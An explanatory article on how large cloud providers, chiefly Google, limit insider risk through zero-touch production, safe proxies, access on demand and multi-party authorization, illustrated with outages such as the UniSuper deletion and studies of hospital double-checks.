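# Zero-touch production and multi-party authorization at large cloud providers

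## What a cloud provider's engineers can reach, and why one person acting alone is the concern

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. The largest, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), are called hyperscalers. Other organizations keep their email, databases and programs on the hyperscalers' machines, which the hyperscalers' own engineers maintain. To repair a system, an engineer may have to stop it, change it or look at what it holds, and anyone with that much power over a system could also misuse it.

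Hyperscalers therefore limit what their own staff can do. Google has published the most about its limits. Its main controls are zero-touch production, which stops staff from working directly on live systems during routine tasks; multi-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve a request; Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks whether a program is allowed to run; and break-glass access, which lets staff bypass the other controls in an emergency.

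### Production and its identities

Production means the live systems that serve users and customers, as opposed to those used for development and testing. At Google, site reliability engineers (SREs) keep production services running, and they try to write software to do as much of that work as possible.

Site reliability engineers at Google rarely deal with a particular computer. They submit jobs to a system called Borg, which Google describes in a book on site reliability engineering. A job may consist of thousands of identical copies of one program. Borg finds machines with enough processing power and memory, starts the copies, monitors them, and restarts any that fail, possibly on a different machine. Programs have to be able to move because thousands of machines break each year in a single cluster. Borg runs Search, Maps and YouTube, and Google launches more than 4 billion containers,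 or packaged programs, on it every week (Lees and Chuvakin, *How Google Does It*, 2025).

When a program can run on almost any machine, and shared machines hold data from many customers, a request's source address is a poor guide to whether a service should answer it. Google instead attaches permissions to a service identity, the account under which a program runs. When Borg starts a job, it gives the job cryptographic credentials. The job presents them whenever it contacts another service, which checks what that identity is allowed to access. Several jobs can share one identity. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, only the employees responsible for running a service, typically its SREs, can deploy or modify jobs under its identity.

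Gmail needs people's address books, so its service identity has permission to query the service that stores contacts. In a 2024 overview of its infrastructure, Google acknowledges that this permission alone would let Gmail request any user's contacts at any time. Google limits the permission with a short-lived ticket, which proves that a request is on behalf of one particular user, and the contacts service returns only that user's data. The ticket is a safeguard between programs, and people get access by a different route.

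Engineers can gain access to production through a production role, which Google defines in a June 2024 document on protecting its production services as an identity that can run workloads in production. "Production role" and "service identity" look like two names for nearly the same thing, though Google tends to use the first when discussing people and the second when discussing programs. On Borg, people can be members of such a role, which lets them read, write or delete the data it owns and execute code with its authority. Members can therefore do whatever the role's programs can do. Google made the same point in 2019, when it wrote that trusting a job's identity had meant trusting all of its privileged human users as well.

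A hypothetical SRE with permanent membership in an email service's production role can read, alter or erase stored messages. The SRE can also run their own program under that role, and other services will accept its credentials as they would the real email service's. According to Google, an SRE who can also open a shell (a command line on the machine itself) could change how a running program behaves, copy out credentials and use them to keep lasting access.

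Many engineers at a cloud provider may have potentially dangerous access. In their 2019 conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that a healthy on-call rotation needs 14 SREs. They calculated that 100 services would therefore give 1,400 people such access, and used that number to work out the odds of a serious accident.

### Malice, stolen accounts and mistakes

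Google calls this danger insider risk. Its definition covers employees who use their knowledge of the organization, or their access to it, to do something malicious, and outside attackers who do the same with an employee's stolen credentials. Grouping the two makes sense because an attacker who has taken over an engineer's account can do what the engineer can do, and the systems involved have little besides the account to identify who is using it.

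Elsewhere Google defines insiders more broadly, to include former employees, contractors and other business partners who have or had authorized access. The broader definition matters to an AI developer that runs its model on a hyperscaler's machines, because engineers it neither employs nor supervises may be able to reach the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and most of what a thief would need to run a copy). In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka argued with staff of the AI company Anthropic over whether people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft with access to the machines that process its weights count as "insiders". This matters because Anthropic did not commit, in version 2.2 of its policy, to stopping insiders with that kind of access.

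Definitions of insider risk differ on whether to include honest mistakes. *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter by Adkins, Huska and Barnason in a 2020 book from Google, counts negligent and accidental harm. The narrower definition leaves it out, and it is probably clearer to keep the term for malice and stolen accounts and treat mistakes separately. In practice, engineers have to plan for all three together. Czapiński and Wolafka opened their talk with three examples. In the first, an SRE means to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users but types the name of the wrong cluster. In the second, an SRE, or someone with an SRE's credentials, brings the service down on purpose. In the third, an SRE has a hasty, unreviewed script for deleting old data, and a misplaced wildcard applies the deletion to every machine at once.

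AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes a mistake similar to the mistyped cluster name. On February 28, 2017, the team behind S3, AWS's storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. At 9:37 a.m., an authorized engineer following an established playbook ran a command to remove a small number of servers, but got one of the inputs wrong. The command removed a larger set, including servers that two other subsystems needed. Both subsystems then needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was not operating normally again until 1:54 p.m.

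AWS responded by changing the tool to remove capacity more slowly and adding a safeguard that stops it from taking any subsystem below its minimum required capacity. These limits work equally well if an engineer runs the same command to break S3 deliberately, or if a thief runs it with the engineer's password, although either might look for a different command. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues make the general argument by asking readers to imagine the damage they could do to their employer on purpose, and then the worst mistake they could make with good intentions. The remedy in both cases is to limit what each person's account can do, even if the company trusts that person.

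Limits of this kind also help when an engineer is coerced, a case that involves no malicious employee, stolen account or mistake. Adkins and colleagues imagine an SRE who hands over a website's encryption keys because a stranger has threatened the SRE's family. There is still some protection if the SRE's account cannot release the keys by itself.

Controls that catch mistakes do not always stop malice, though. Making an engineer retype a cluster's name catches typos but will not stop someone who means to do harm. Logs let others trace what an honest engineer did, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a motivated and knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that log interactive sessions. Controls that hold against a determined attacker will mostly catch accidents too.

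### Unilateral access

The dangerous cases all require only one person or one account. Google calls access "unilateral" when one person can use it without another authorized person's approval.

The definition does not mention records, reasons or time limits. Access is unilateral if nobody else had to agree to it, even if the engineer has to type in a justification, the system logs every command, and the engineer's powers expire at the end of the day. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a design of roughly this sort, in which SREs can reach user data only through an intermediary program that logs each request, narrows what a query can return and limits the rate of queries. They class the data as only partially protected because one person can still get at it alone. A log helps investigators only after the data has been taken, though the prospect of an investigation may deter some people.

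Google dismissed an engineer in July 2010 and later confirmed that the engineer had broken its privacy policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*. It was the second such dismissal at the company. The website Gawker alleged that the engineer had looked into the accounts of four teenagers, whom the engineer knew through a technology group in Seattle, but Google would not confirm the details. The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* identified the person as a site reliability engineer with access to Gmail messages, chat conversations and the phone records of Google Voice users. The engineer also allegedly got off a block list after one of the teenagers cut off contact, which would mean changing data as well as reading it. Neither report suggests that a colleague had to approve any of this. Google's monitoring does not seem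 to have uncovered the conduct, since the dismissal followed complaints from parents and children, according to The Independent.

### Two routes into a production service

Membership in a role is a form of administrative access that lets an engineer log in, issue commands, or use the role's powers on the data directly. Google names one other main way to reach a production service, the software supply chain, which is the path a program takes from source code to running job. An engineer who uses this route doesn't have to access the data directly, because the service does it for them.

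At Google, an engineer normally writes a change to the source code and at least one other engineer reviews it. A central build system then turns the code into a program and packages it in a container. Borg runs the container under the service's identity, with a configuration that sets the job's options. A dishonest engineer who could skip the review could add a few lines to the email service that copy certain messages to a place where the engineer can collect them. The email service routinely reads messages, so its permissions would allow this, and no one would need to log in to anything. The engineer might get the same result by changing a configuration setting or by substituting a program built on a private computer.

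Adkins and colleagues give the example of an engineer who resents a poor performance review and plants a backdoor that steals user data. Outsiders also plant malicious code, and Lees and Chuvakin cite the attacks on SolarWinds and Codecov.

A control on one of these routes leaves the other open. If a provider abolished every login and role membership but let engineers deploy unreviewed code, the backdoor in the email service would still work. Czapiński and Wolafka considered the opposite case, in which the system that starts jobs checks that every program and configuration has been peer reviewed. An SRE acting alone could still shut down a job or restore an old version with a known security flaw. The old version presumably passed its own review, so checking where the code came from would not prevent this. Google therefore needs both zero-touch production, for administrative access, and Binary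 Authorization for Borg, for the supply chain. It has separate controls for physical access to the machines in its data centers.

### Why engineers keep some access

After the 2010 dismissal, Bill Coughran, Google's senior vice-president for engineering, told reporters that a limited number of people would always need access to these systems for the company to operate them properly. Google's position has not changed much since. A 2024 Google document says that permanent membership in production roles invites accidents and abuse, but that removing access completely may not be viable because SREs have to be able to maintain their services. Beekley and Bird, two Google SREs, gave more practical reasons in their 2022 talk, *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*. Engineers have limited time to automate things, and they cannot always predict what will need changing, especially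 during an incident.

The AWS outage of October 2025 bears them out, all the more so because it began inside the automation. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service that programs find through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one component draws up plans of which addresses to use, and three independent copies of another component apply them. Late on October 19, one copy fell unusually far behind and applied an old plan on top of a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the plan that had just been applied. Programs could no longer find DynamoDB at its main regional address. The deletion also left the system in a state in which none of the copies could apply a new plan, so operators had to intervene manually.

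It took AWS's engineers until 2:25 a.m. to restore the DNS records. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages the physical servers under AWS's virtual machines had lost contact with many of those servers, and it collapsed under the work of reconnecting. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they throttled the incoming work and began restarting selected hosts at 4:14 a.m., and the system had reconnected to all its servers by 5:28. A provider cannot draw up a list of permitted commands for a repair nobody has foreseen, so some of its engineers need wider powers than their daily work requires, or at least a way to get them quickly.

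## Zero-touch production: keeping people's hands off live systems

Zero-touch production is a rule that changes to live systems at Google should be made in one of three ways: through automation that runs without a person, through software that checks the change beforehand, or through an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit trail. Czapiński and Wolafka presented the rule in 2019 and credited the wording to Seth Hettich, a former technical lead for production at Google.

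The name is a little misleading, because people still act on production by the second and third routes, but through systems that limit or record what they do. Google describes the three routes as a goal, so some operations presumably still fall outside them.

Google's first concern seems to have been reliability. Czapiński and Wolafka aimed to make production safer and prevent outages, and in a 2020 book Google estimated that the approach could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Because of this focus, the rule was worded to cover changes. Read literally, it does not forbid an engineer from copying a customer's messages, since copying changes nothing. Google closes this gap with tools that control engineers' access to user data, both for reading and for writing.

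### Which route engineers should try first

Beekley and Bird explained in 2022 how their team ranks the three routes, with the middle route split in two. An engineer must use the highest-ranked method that will do the job.

Automation comes first and makes the vast majority of the team's changes without anyone starting or watching them. For example, when the team adds or replaces machines, the new ones get different network addresses, and several services need updating before traffic can reach them. The team built a pipeline that finds the new machines and updates those services. A new machine can take several days to be ready for jobs, but the team preferred the delay to the errors people would make by hand.

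The next method is manual work with a tool that limits the engineer to a fixed sequence of steps. The team's software tests run automatically before each release, except for one that requires somebody to press a physical button. A tool starts that test, and the tester presses the button and then approves the release, all within a couple of minutes. When engineers have to use this method because automation is missing or has failed, they file a request to build or repair the automation.

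If no tool can make the change, an engineer can ask to run a specific command, stating the reason. A colleague, usually on the same team, approves or refuses the request. If the colleague approves, the engineer can run that command once. Beekley's example was an incident in which automation had failed to steer traffic away from a troubled region and somebody had to do it by hand. The team also uses this method to replace a few credentials that span several teams' systems. Automating that job would save a couple of hours a year, which the team did not think worth the engineering time.

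Break-glass access comes last, for incidents in which the tools cannot make an urgent change and the approval system is down too.

The team began enforcing this order at the start of 2022. Its use of individually approved commands then fell by half from the previous year, and nobody on the team can now routinely reach production alone. These results come from one team, which runs security services and so has more reason than most to be strict. Beekley warned that other teams at Google may work differently.

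It is debatable whether a command approved by a colleague counts as checked by software. Google's later wording avoids the question by naming safe proxies as the middle route. A safe proxy is a program that runs only permitted commands for an engineer, and it can require a colleague's approval first.

### Keeping automation in check

Taking power away from engineers means giving much of it to automation. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes two cases where this went wrong at Google. In the first, an engineer tried to erase one rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which speeds up responses by keeping copies of data close to users. A bug in the query selected every machine in the network, and the cleanup took two days. In the second, the data used by a script for disposing of retired switches changed, so the script began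 to match all the switches that spread incoming traffic across Google's data centers. Luckily, the switches kept working after the script marked them for disposal.

Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out in *Design for Recovery* that automation without a safety check can change production so suddenly that the change looks like an attack. Czapiński and Wolafka proposed three limits: delegated authority, safety checks and rate limits.

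Delegated authority means that an automated system gets only the permissions its task requires. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the risk of broader permissions with a program that distributes configuration files to web servers by logging in to each one. The same login lets the program stop the servers permanently, run other software on them or read their data, so anyone who steals its credentials can do the same to every server. If the program can only hand over a configuration file, a thief can do much less. A malicious file could still do harm, so Barrett and colleagues suggest having a separate system sign each file before the servers accept it.

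Since 2009, Google has run a central safety-check service called SRSly. Before an automated system acts, it sends SRSly the proposed action and the name of its target. SRSly gathers current data, checks the request against the relevant constraints, and returns a yes or no with a reason. One constraint allows a reboot only if no customer's virtual machine is running on the computer. Another blocks disruptive work on Web Search if its on-call engineer has recently received an alert. SRSly can also stop approving an action when recent approvals have caused damage, for instance if the last few upgrades to one type of switch broke the switches.

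Rate limits restrict how much can change at once. Perot and Schulman give the example of a rule that at most 1% of a data center's load-balancing switches can go to disposal per hour. Under that rule, the faulty script would have disposed of very few switches before somebody noticed. Barrett and colleagues recommend building the limiter separately from the automation, so that one bug is unlikely to break both. Each machine would then reject any change without a signed token from the limiter.

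These limits need exceptions, and the exceptions bring back some of the risk. Engineers can force SRSly to approve an action or switch off a constraint, perhaps to install an urgent security patch faster than the usual limit allows. These overrides expire automatically. SRSly's own configuration can also be wrong, so Google tests changes to it and rolls them out slowly.

The best figures on whether such limits work come from Google's data center networks. In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues found that at least 58% of outages in those networks since 2018 resulted from management operations such as upgrades and repairs. Google put a thin layer of proxies between the systems that plan changes and the network, and only the proxies can make the changes. In most cases, the proxies require traffic to be moved off equipment before anyone works on it, and they block the move if it would leave the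 rest of the network with too little capacity.

In one incident, a bug altered the plans for all of Google's data center networks, and automated systems began a huge number of changes to match the faulty plans. The proxies let only a few changes through, and these did no damage because the equipment was carrying no traffic. The growing backlog alerted engineers.

Over five years, the total duration of incidents, adjusted for network growth, fell by 82%. Liu and colleagues could not run a controlled trial, and the network kept changing, so they cannot prove that the proxies caused the fall. They credit the proxies with most of it because Google made no other comparable investment in network reliability during those years. The figure covers outages, and the researchers did not test how well the proxies would stop an engineer who tried to bypass them.

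Automation still fails. On August 20, 2026, planned work on fiber-optic cables reduced the network capacity between data centers in Google's Oregon region, and the system that should have rerouted traffic did not do so properly. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes and that engineers reduced it by moving traffic away themselves. The company promised stricter safety checks before routine maintenance. Czapiński and Wolafka had already argued that engineers need to fix a mistake in automation only once, whereas people join and leave a team and each newcomer can repeat an old mistake.

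### A command's path through a safe proxy

Google's engineers do most administrative work by typing commands into tools, some of which can switch off a server. Adding logs and approvals to every tool would have been a lot of work, so Google built Tool Proxy, a single program that runs the other tools on an engineer's behalf. Google's 2020 book describes how one command passes through it.

The process depends on a short policy file. The book's example covers the `borg` tool, which engineers use to control jobs on Borg. It has the proxy run the latest version of the tool, lets members of a group called `admin` use it with any parameters, and requires approval from someone in a second group, `admin-leads`. It also includes a test that pairs a sample command with the expected policy decision, which presumably lets Google catch a faulty edit before it takes effect.

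Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job. The usual command is `borg kill` followed by the details of the job. The engineer types the same thing with `tool-proxy-cli --proxy_address admin-proxy` in front, and the workstation sends the request to the proxy instead of to Borg. The proxy then works through the following steps:

1. It logs the request, and it goes on to log every check it makes.
2. It looks up whether the engineer belongs to `admin`.
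3. It waits for a member of `admin-leads` to approve the command.
4. Once it has the approval, it runs the command, waits for the result and sends the engineer the output along with any error messages.

The engineer never connects to the server. Google also changed its servers to refuse administrative commands that don't come through the proxy, except in emergencies. Otherwise, an engineer could bypass the proxy by leaving off the first part of the line.

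The example policy allows any parameters, so it won't stop an engineer who types the name of the wrong cluster. The engineer is in the right group and the tool is permitted, so the approver is the only protection against the typo. Google can write narrower policies, such as one that lets engineers check a service's memory use without approval but requires approval to delete files. The proxy can also slow down a series of restarts so that a mistake affects only a few machines at first.

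### The proxy's own weaknesses

If every engineer depends on a proxy and it fails, or a service it relies on fails, nobody can do administrative work by the normal route. Google runs several copies of the proxy and requires the teams behind its dependencies to commit to a level of reliability and provide an emergency contact. All this takes money and staff time. Engineers may also resent losing their direct connections, and Google tries to win them over by ensuring they can still get access during an emergency.

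The policy files can contain errors too. Google gives its teams templates, or generates settings for them, so that the defaults are safe. But a team that copies a bad template copies its errors too. Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, which draws on the security firm's work for companies that have built such systems, lists insecure templates among the common problems.

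An attacker might also try to take over the proxy. Google responds that the proxy has little power of its own, since it forwards the engineer's identity and acts on the engineer's behalf. This safeguard works only if the target system can verify that identity independently. Otherwise, whoever controls the proxy could claim to be acting for any engineer.

In one design that Czapiński and Wolafka sketched, the engineers responsible for a service could reach it only through a proxy, but the engineers who maintained the proxy were under no such restriction. Their final design requires the maintainers to go through a proxy as well.

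Doyensec adds that the proxy decides who may do what by consulting lists of group members, so an engineer who can edit those lists can bypass the controls, however carefully the proxy's code is written. In Google's example, the controls depend on who can add names to `admin` and `admin-leads`. Logs need attention as well, because a command's output may contain passwords or customer data, which a thief could find in any log that keeps the output. Doyensec also observes that operations teams usually drive these projects and tend to put keeping services running ahead of keeping data confidential. Google's rule is consistent with that priority, since it mentions changes but not reading.

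### No Persons and access on demand

No Persons, or NoPe, is Google's name for the controls that remove people's direct access to production. Google can apply them more or less strictly depending on how sensitive a service is and how ready it is for them. Under NoPe, Google can require approval and a business reason for each request, restrict engineers to safe proxies, end permanent membership of production roles, and regularly audit engineers' requests.

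Access on demand replaces permanent membership in a role. An engineer who used to be a member becomes an eligible member, which by itself gives them none of the role's powers. To use those powers, the engineer must request actual membership, give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person. The membership then typically lasts less than a day. Google compares this to `sudo`, a Unix command that lets a user run a command with another account's powers, but `sudo` does not require a colleague's approval.

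A hypothetical SRE with standing access to stored email could read, alter or erase it at any time. Under access on demand, neither the SRE nor a thief who has stolen the SRE's account can do so unless a grant is active.

A grant is temporary, but while it lasts it allows much more than a command sent through a proxy. Someone approving `borg kill` can see which job will stop, whereas someone approving a grant gives an engineer a role's powers for several hours and has to trust the engineer to use them for the stated reason. Google logs and monitors what engineers do during a grant, but that may not stop someone who needs only a few minutes to do damage. It makes sense that Google prefers proxies and uses grants as a fallback. Google says that proxies have largely removed the need for grants, and that grants for its most sensitive roles are exceedingly rare. It manually reviews each of those,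 partly to work out what new tool would have made the grant unnecessary.

Google applies the strictest settings to its foundational services, such as identity management, whose compromise could affect all its products. It also names Borg, the Spanner database and two customer products, Filestore and Cloud SQL. Other services may take longer to adopt the controls because of their requirements, and Google does not say what proportion have adopted them. Czapiński and Wolafka suggested that a company could track its progress by counting, for example, the people who still belong to production groups or the times engineers used an emergency procedure when there was no emergency.

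### How Google withdrew the shell

Proxies and temporary grants would achieve little if engineers could still log in to the underlying machines, as Google's engineers could for years. They administered machines through SSH, a standard tool for opening a shell on a remote computer, and much of Google's early automation consisted of scripts that also used SSH. To run most commands this way, people needed root access, meaning complete control, on many machines.

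Google's site reliability engineering book describes a first step away from this. Growing concern about sophisticated attackers led Google to cut SREs' privileges to the minimum their jobs required. Instead of using SSH, scripts now called programs named Admin Servers, which made specific changes for authorized callers and logged each request and who made it. An SRE could now be allowed to install software on a machine without also being able to read the logs stored there.

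Google still kept SSH after introducing Borg. Engineers sometimes needed it to diagnose faults, and it helped teach people how the layers of a system fit together. More sophisticated tools might also be unavailable in a disaster. Google therefore withdrew SSH in stages.

Google started by finding out who was using SSH. A central system called HIBA (host identity-based monitoring authorization) let Google see all SSH use and enforce strict rules about who could connect. Google also ran software that looks for malicious behavior in the commands people typed. Google concedes that a clever user can evade it by disguising a command.

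Google then removed shell access to production for most of its staff and gave them alternatives suited to their needs. Teams that had used SSH only to run a few known commands from a playbook got narrow interfaces, each of which performs a few specific tasks. Google prefers this option because an interface with five functions is easier to secure and audit than a shell in which an engineer can do almost anything.

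Other teams could not predict which commands they would need. Their machines now run a small program that accepts commands only from a proxy operated by a security team. The proxy allows or rejects each command based on its arguments, the reason given and how many similar commands have come through recently, and it can require a colleague's approval. If no playbook covers a failure, engineers can still run an unusual command once someone else has agreed to it.

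A few teams that work on the lowest layers of Google's infrastructure still have real shell access, because proxies are impractical for their hardest problems. They need another person's approval to use it, and Google keeps a complete transcript of each session. Development teams can still open shells on test machines that run no production services. Google lets someone open a production shell without another person's approval only when its staff would otherwise be locked out of their own systems.

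### What zero touch does not mean

Zero-touch production is easy to confuse with several similar-sounding terms. Zero trust networking, for example, is about where a request comes from. Barrett and colleagues explain that a laptop plugged in at a company's conference room gets no more access than it would in a café, and the company decides what to allow based on the user's and device's credentials. A company could follow this principle and still let a properly identified engineer delete a database by hand.

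Zero standing access means that no engineer holds privileged access permanently and each use requires a request. Google's version is access on demand. A company could have zero standing access without zero touch if its engineers requested an hour's access and then opened a shell. Beekley and Bird reported that nobody on their team had unilateral access by default. This arrangement was close to zero standing access, but it also required a second person except in emergencies.

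The strictest designs give operators no technical means of reaching customer data, such as a login or command, so there is no access for a colleague to approve. Google's zero-touch rule is much less strict because it includes an emergency route. Beekley described the work as moving toward zero human access and acknowledged that it may never get there.

### The UniSuper deletion

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund that has more than 647,000 members and had over A$135 billion invested in 2024. It ran many of its systems in a private cloud, a set of virtual machines that Google hosted for it alone. In early May 2024 the private cloud disappeared. UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

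The cause dated from early 2023, when Google operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool because UniSuper needed its capacity in a particular place. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the operators followed internal protocols but left one field blank. The tool filled it with a default that nobody knew about, which set a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, an automated process deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

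In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that it had kept duplicates in two places to protect against this kind of loss, and that the deletion removed both. Its backups survived, some with another provider and others in a separate Google storage service.

The setup took the middle of the three routes, because the operators used a tool to do a job that automation could not yet do. On Beekley and Bird's list, it is manual work guided by a tool. Google's account calls the setup an "exception process", but there was no emergency, and nothing in the account suggests that the operators bypassed a control. The deletion a year later took the first route, since a machine did it without anyone's involvement. Both changes therefore fit the rule, or at least its outward form. The weak point was the software check, because the tool accepted a blank field that eventually led to the deletion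 of the customer's systems.

A second approver would probably not have helped. They could have noticed the empty field, but an empty optional field looks harmless, and no one knew what this one would do. A log would have recorded the mistake without preventing it. Delegated authority would not have helped much either if part of the automation's purpose was to delete private clouds at the end of their term.

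The simplest remedy would have been for the tool to require a value. A safety check at the moment of deletion would have been better, because it would have worked whatever the original mistake was. Google already had such checks elsewhere. SRSly would not approve the reboot of a machine with virtual machines running on it, and Czapiński and Wolafka's examples included a check that stops anyone from shutting down a service with live traffic. A similar check would have found hundreds of virtual machines in use. An ordinary rate limit would have allowed the deletion, since it affected only one private cloud, but a limit that forbade deleting both locations together might have saved one of them.

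Google had some warning of the general problem. Its site reliability engineering book describes a very large database cluster that engineers had configured not to use the first disk in each machine. A year later, an automated system treated any machine with an unused first disk as holding no data and wiped the whole cluster, though Google had other copies. In 2020, Joyner and colleagues warned that a fixed time offset in code may be a "time bomb".

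After the deletion, Google Cloud checked all its other private clouds for the same fault and corrected the behavior that had marked such clouds for deletion. It had already retired the internal tool in late 2023 and automated the task, which customers now control. This moved the setup from the middle route of the zero-touch rule to the first.

Automated changes can still contain errors such as blank fields. On June 12, 2025, a change to Google Cloud's usage policies went into a database with some fields unintentionally empty. The database copied the change around the world within seconds, and the program that enforces the policies crashed in every region, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). Google's initial analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, described the trigger as an invalid automated update. Google had introduced the faulty code gradually,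 region by region, consistent with its own rules about rate limits. But the code did not fail until it received the empty fields, and no such limit slowed the spread of the data.

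## Multi-party authorization: requiring a second person

Multi-party authorization (MPA) requires another authorized person to approve a request before it takes effect, so no one can gain access alone. Google applies it to temporary membership in production roles and to any command that its security and reliability organizations consider risky. Google says these commands include shutting down a service and reading or deleting data.

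The idea is much older than cloud computing. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

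Separation of privilege is broader than MPA, since a program can hold the second key. The paper comes closer to MPA in a later passage about administrators. In many systems, a senior administrator could change the access list of any file below them in the hierarchy, even adding their own name, without anyone checking. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed attaching a rule they called a prescript to each access list. When someone tried to change the list, the prescript could log the person's name, delay the change by a day, or wait for a signal from one designated person. It could also hold the change until somebody else attempted the same one, an arrangement they called the "buddy" system. They thought the idea had barely been developed in real computer systems.

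MPA as Google practices it requires the second person only to agree to a change, while the buddy system requires both people to make it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer reports that searches in one of its mailboxes return nothing. An SRE finds that the mailbox's search index is damaged and wants to delete it so that the email service will build a new one. The command deletes data, so it needs approval, and the SRE sends it to a safe proxy along with a reason. In the design that Czapiński and Wolafka sketched, the proxy sends the request to a separate approval service, which notifies the people allowed to approve it. The proxy runs the command only if one of them reviews the request and approves it.

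The reason can be free text, but software can do little with that. Barrett and colleagues recommend a structured justification, a reference to a bug, incident, ticket or customer case that software can look up. When a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, for example, a program can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. A random number will fail the check. A company can introduce such checks gradually. It might first give access only to staff with an open ticket, then restrict them to the data of the customer named in the ticket, for a limited time and with the customer's consent.

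For its more sensitive services, Google requires the justification to cite an ongoing production emergency, which should stop people from looking at data out of curiosity. Under these controls, the engineer Google dismissed in 2010 for reading users' private data would have had to cite such an emergency and persuade a colleague that it called for opening a teenager's account.

A valid ticket proves that a problem exists, but the requested command may have nothing to do with solving it. In the mailbox example, software can confirm that the customer complained and that the mailbox is theirs. The approver has to judge whether deleting the index is a sensible repair and whether the command deletes only the index. A dishonest engineer could also wait for a real emergency and cite it as the reason for the request.

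Waiting for approval takes time, but MPA can sometimes save time during an incident. Barrett and colleagues point out that a team can get a colleague to approve a direct change instead of sending it through version control and code review, without giving anyone broad unilateral access. MPA can also require little engineering work if a company's services share one authorization library. One change to the library makes MPA available in all of them, and a change to a configuration file then switches it on for selected actions.

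### Approving a role and approving a command

The SRE with the damaged index could instead ask for temporary membership in the email service's production role, but the approver would then have to trust the SRE with all of the role's powers. An approver who receives the exact command can check that its mailbox matches the one in the ticket.

Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer approvals of specific actions on small interfaces, though they still see a use for broad approvals in very unusual situations for which nobody has built a specific tool. Specific approvals also help anyone who investigates later, because the log records the exact command and its target. When the approval is for a group membership, the log entry for the grant shows only that someone could have taken many different actions.

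Showing the approver an exact command helps only if the approver can tell from its text what it does. If the SRE asks to run a script, the approver sees the script's name, which may not indicate what the script does. A blank field can be just as unclear, as in the UniSuper deletion. The best interfaces for multi-party authorization have a few functions with obvious effects, such as "delete the search index of this mailbox".

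### Controls with similar names

MPA is easily confused with multi-factor authentication, partly because the names are similar. Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization determines what they may do. Multi-factor authentication makes one person prove their identity in several ways, such as a password and a physical security key. This defends well against a thief who has only the password, but not against a dishonest employee, who has both the password and the key.

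Separation of duties divides a process into steps performed by different people. In an accounts department, one clerk might add new suppliers and another might pay them, so neither alone can invent a supplier and send it money. Under MPA, two people consider the same action.

Google also uses what it calls three-factor authorization, in which a person making a request must confirm it on a separate phone that the company has specially secured. No second person takes part, although the name resembles multi-party authorization.

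| Control | What it requires | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | One person proves their identity in several ways | A thief with a stolen password | A dishonest employee |
| Separation of duties | Different people perform different steps | An employee who would need to perform every step | An employee who can do the damage within one step |
| Multi-party authorization | A second person approves the request | One dishonest employee, or an attacker with one employee's account or workstation | An attacker who controls several employees' workstations |
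| Three-factor authorization | The requester confirms on a secured phone | An attacker who controls many workstations but not the phone | A dishonest employee confirming their own request |

### When a second person is a real check

Requiring approval for every dangerous command catches nothing if the approvers click "yes" each time. A second person is a real check only if they judge the request independently of the requester, understand what it will do, are free to refuse it, and approve it from a device that an attacker who controls the requester's device does not also control.

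Google has written about all four to some extent, but no large cloud provider seems to have published figures on how often its approvers catch a bad request. The best evidence on independence and understanding comes from hospitals and code review experiments.

### Independence

Hospitals have required a form of MPA for decades. In many children's wards, two nurses must check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) studied 298 nurses at one children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know this then compared the dose with the patient's medical record to find errors.

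The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that might influence the second. The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher.

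The nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The ranges of uncertainty for this result and the one for compulsory checks overlap a lot, and nurses who volunteer for a check may be more careful to begin with, so the study does not establish that only voluntary checks work. It also recorded too few independent checks to measure how well they work. Its clearest finding is that when the rule required two people, a second person almost always took part but almost never judged the dose independently. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

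*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, helps explain why. It describes the primed checks as "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and they often knew both the medicine and the patient. One nurse had given the same dose for three shifts and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

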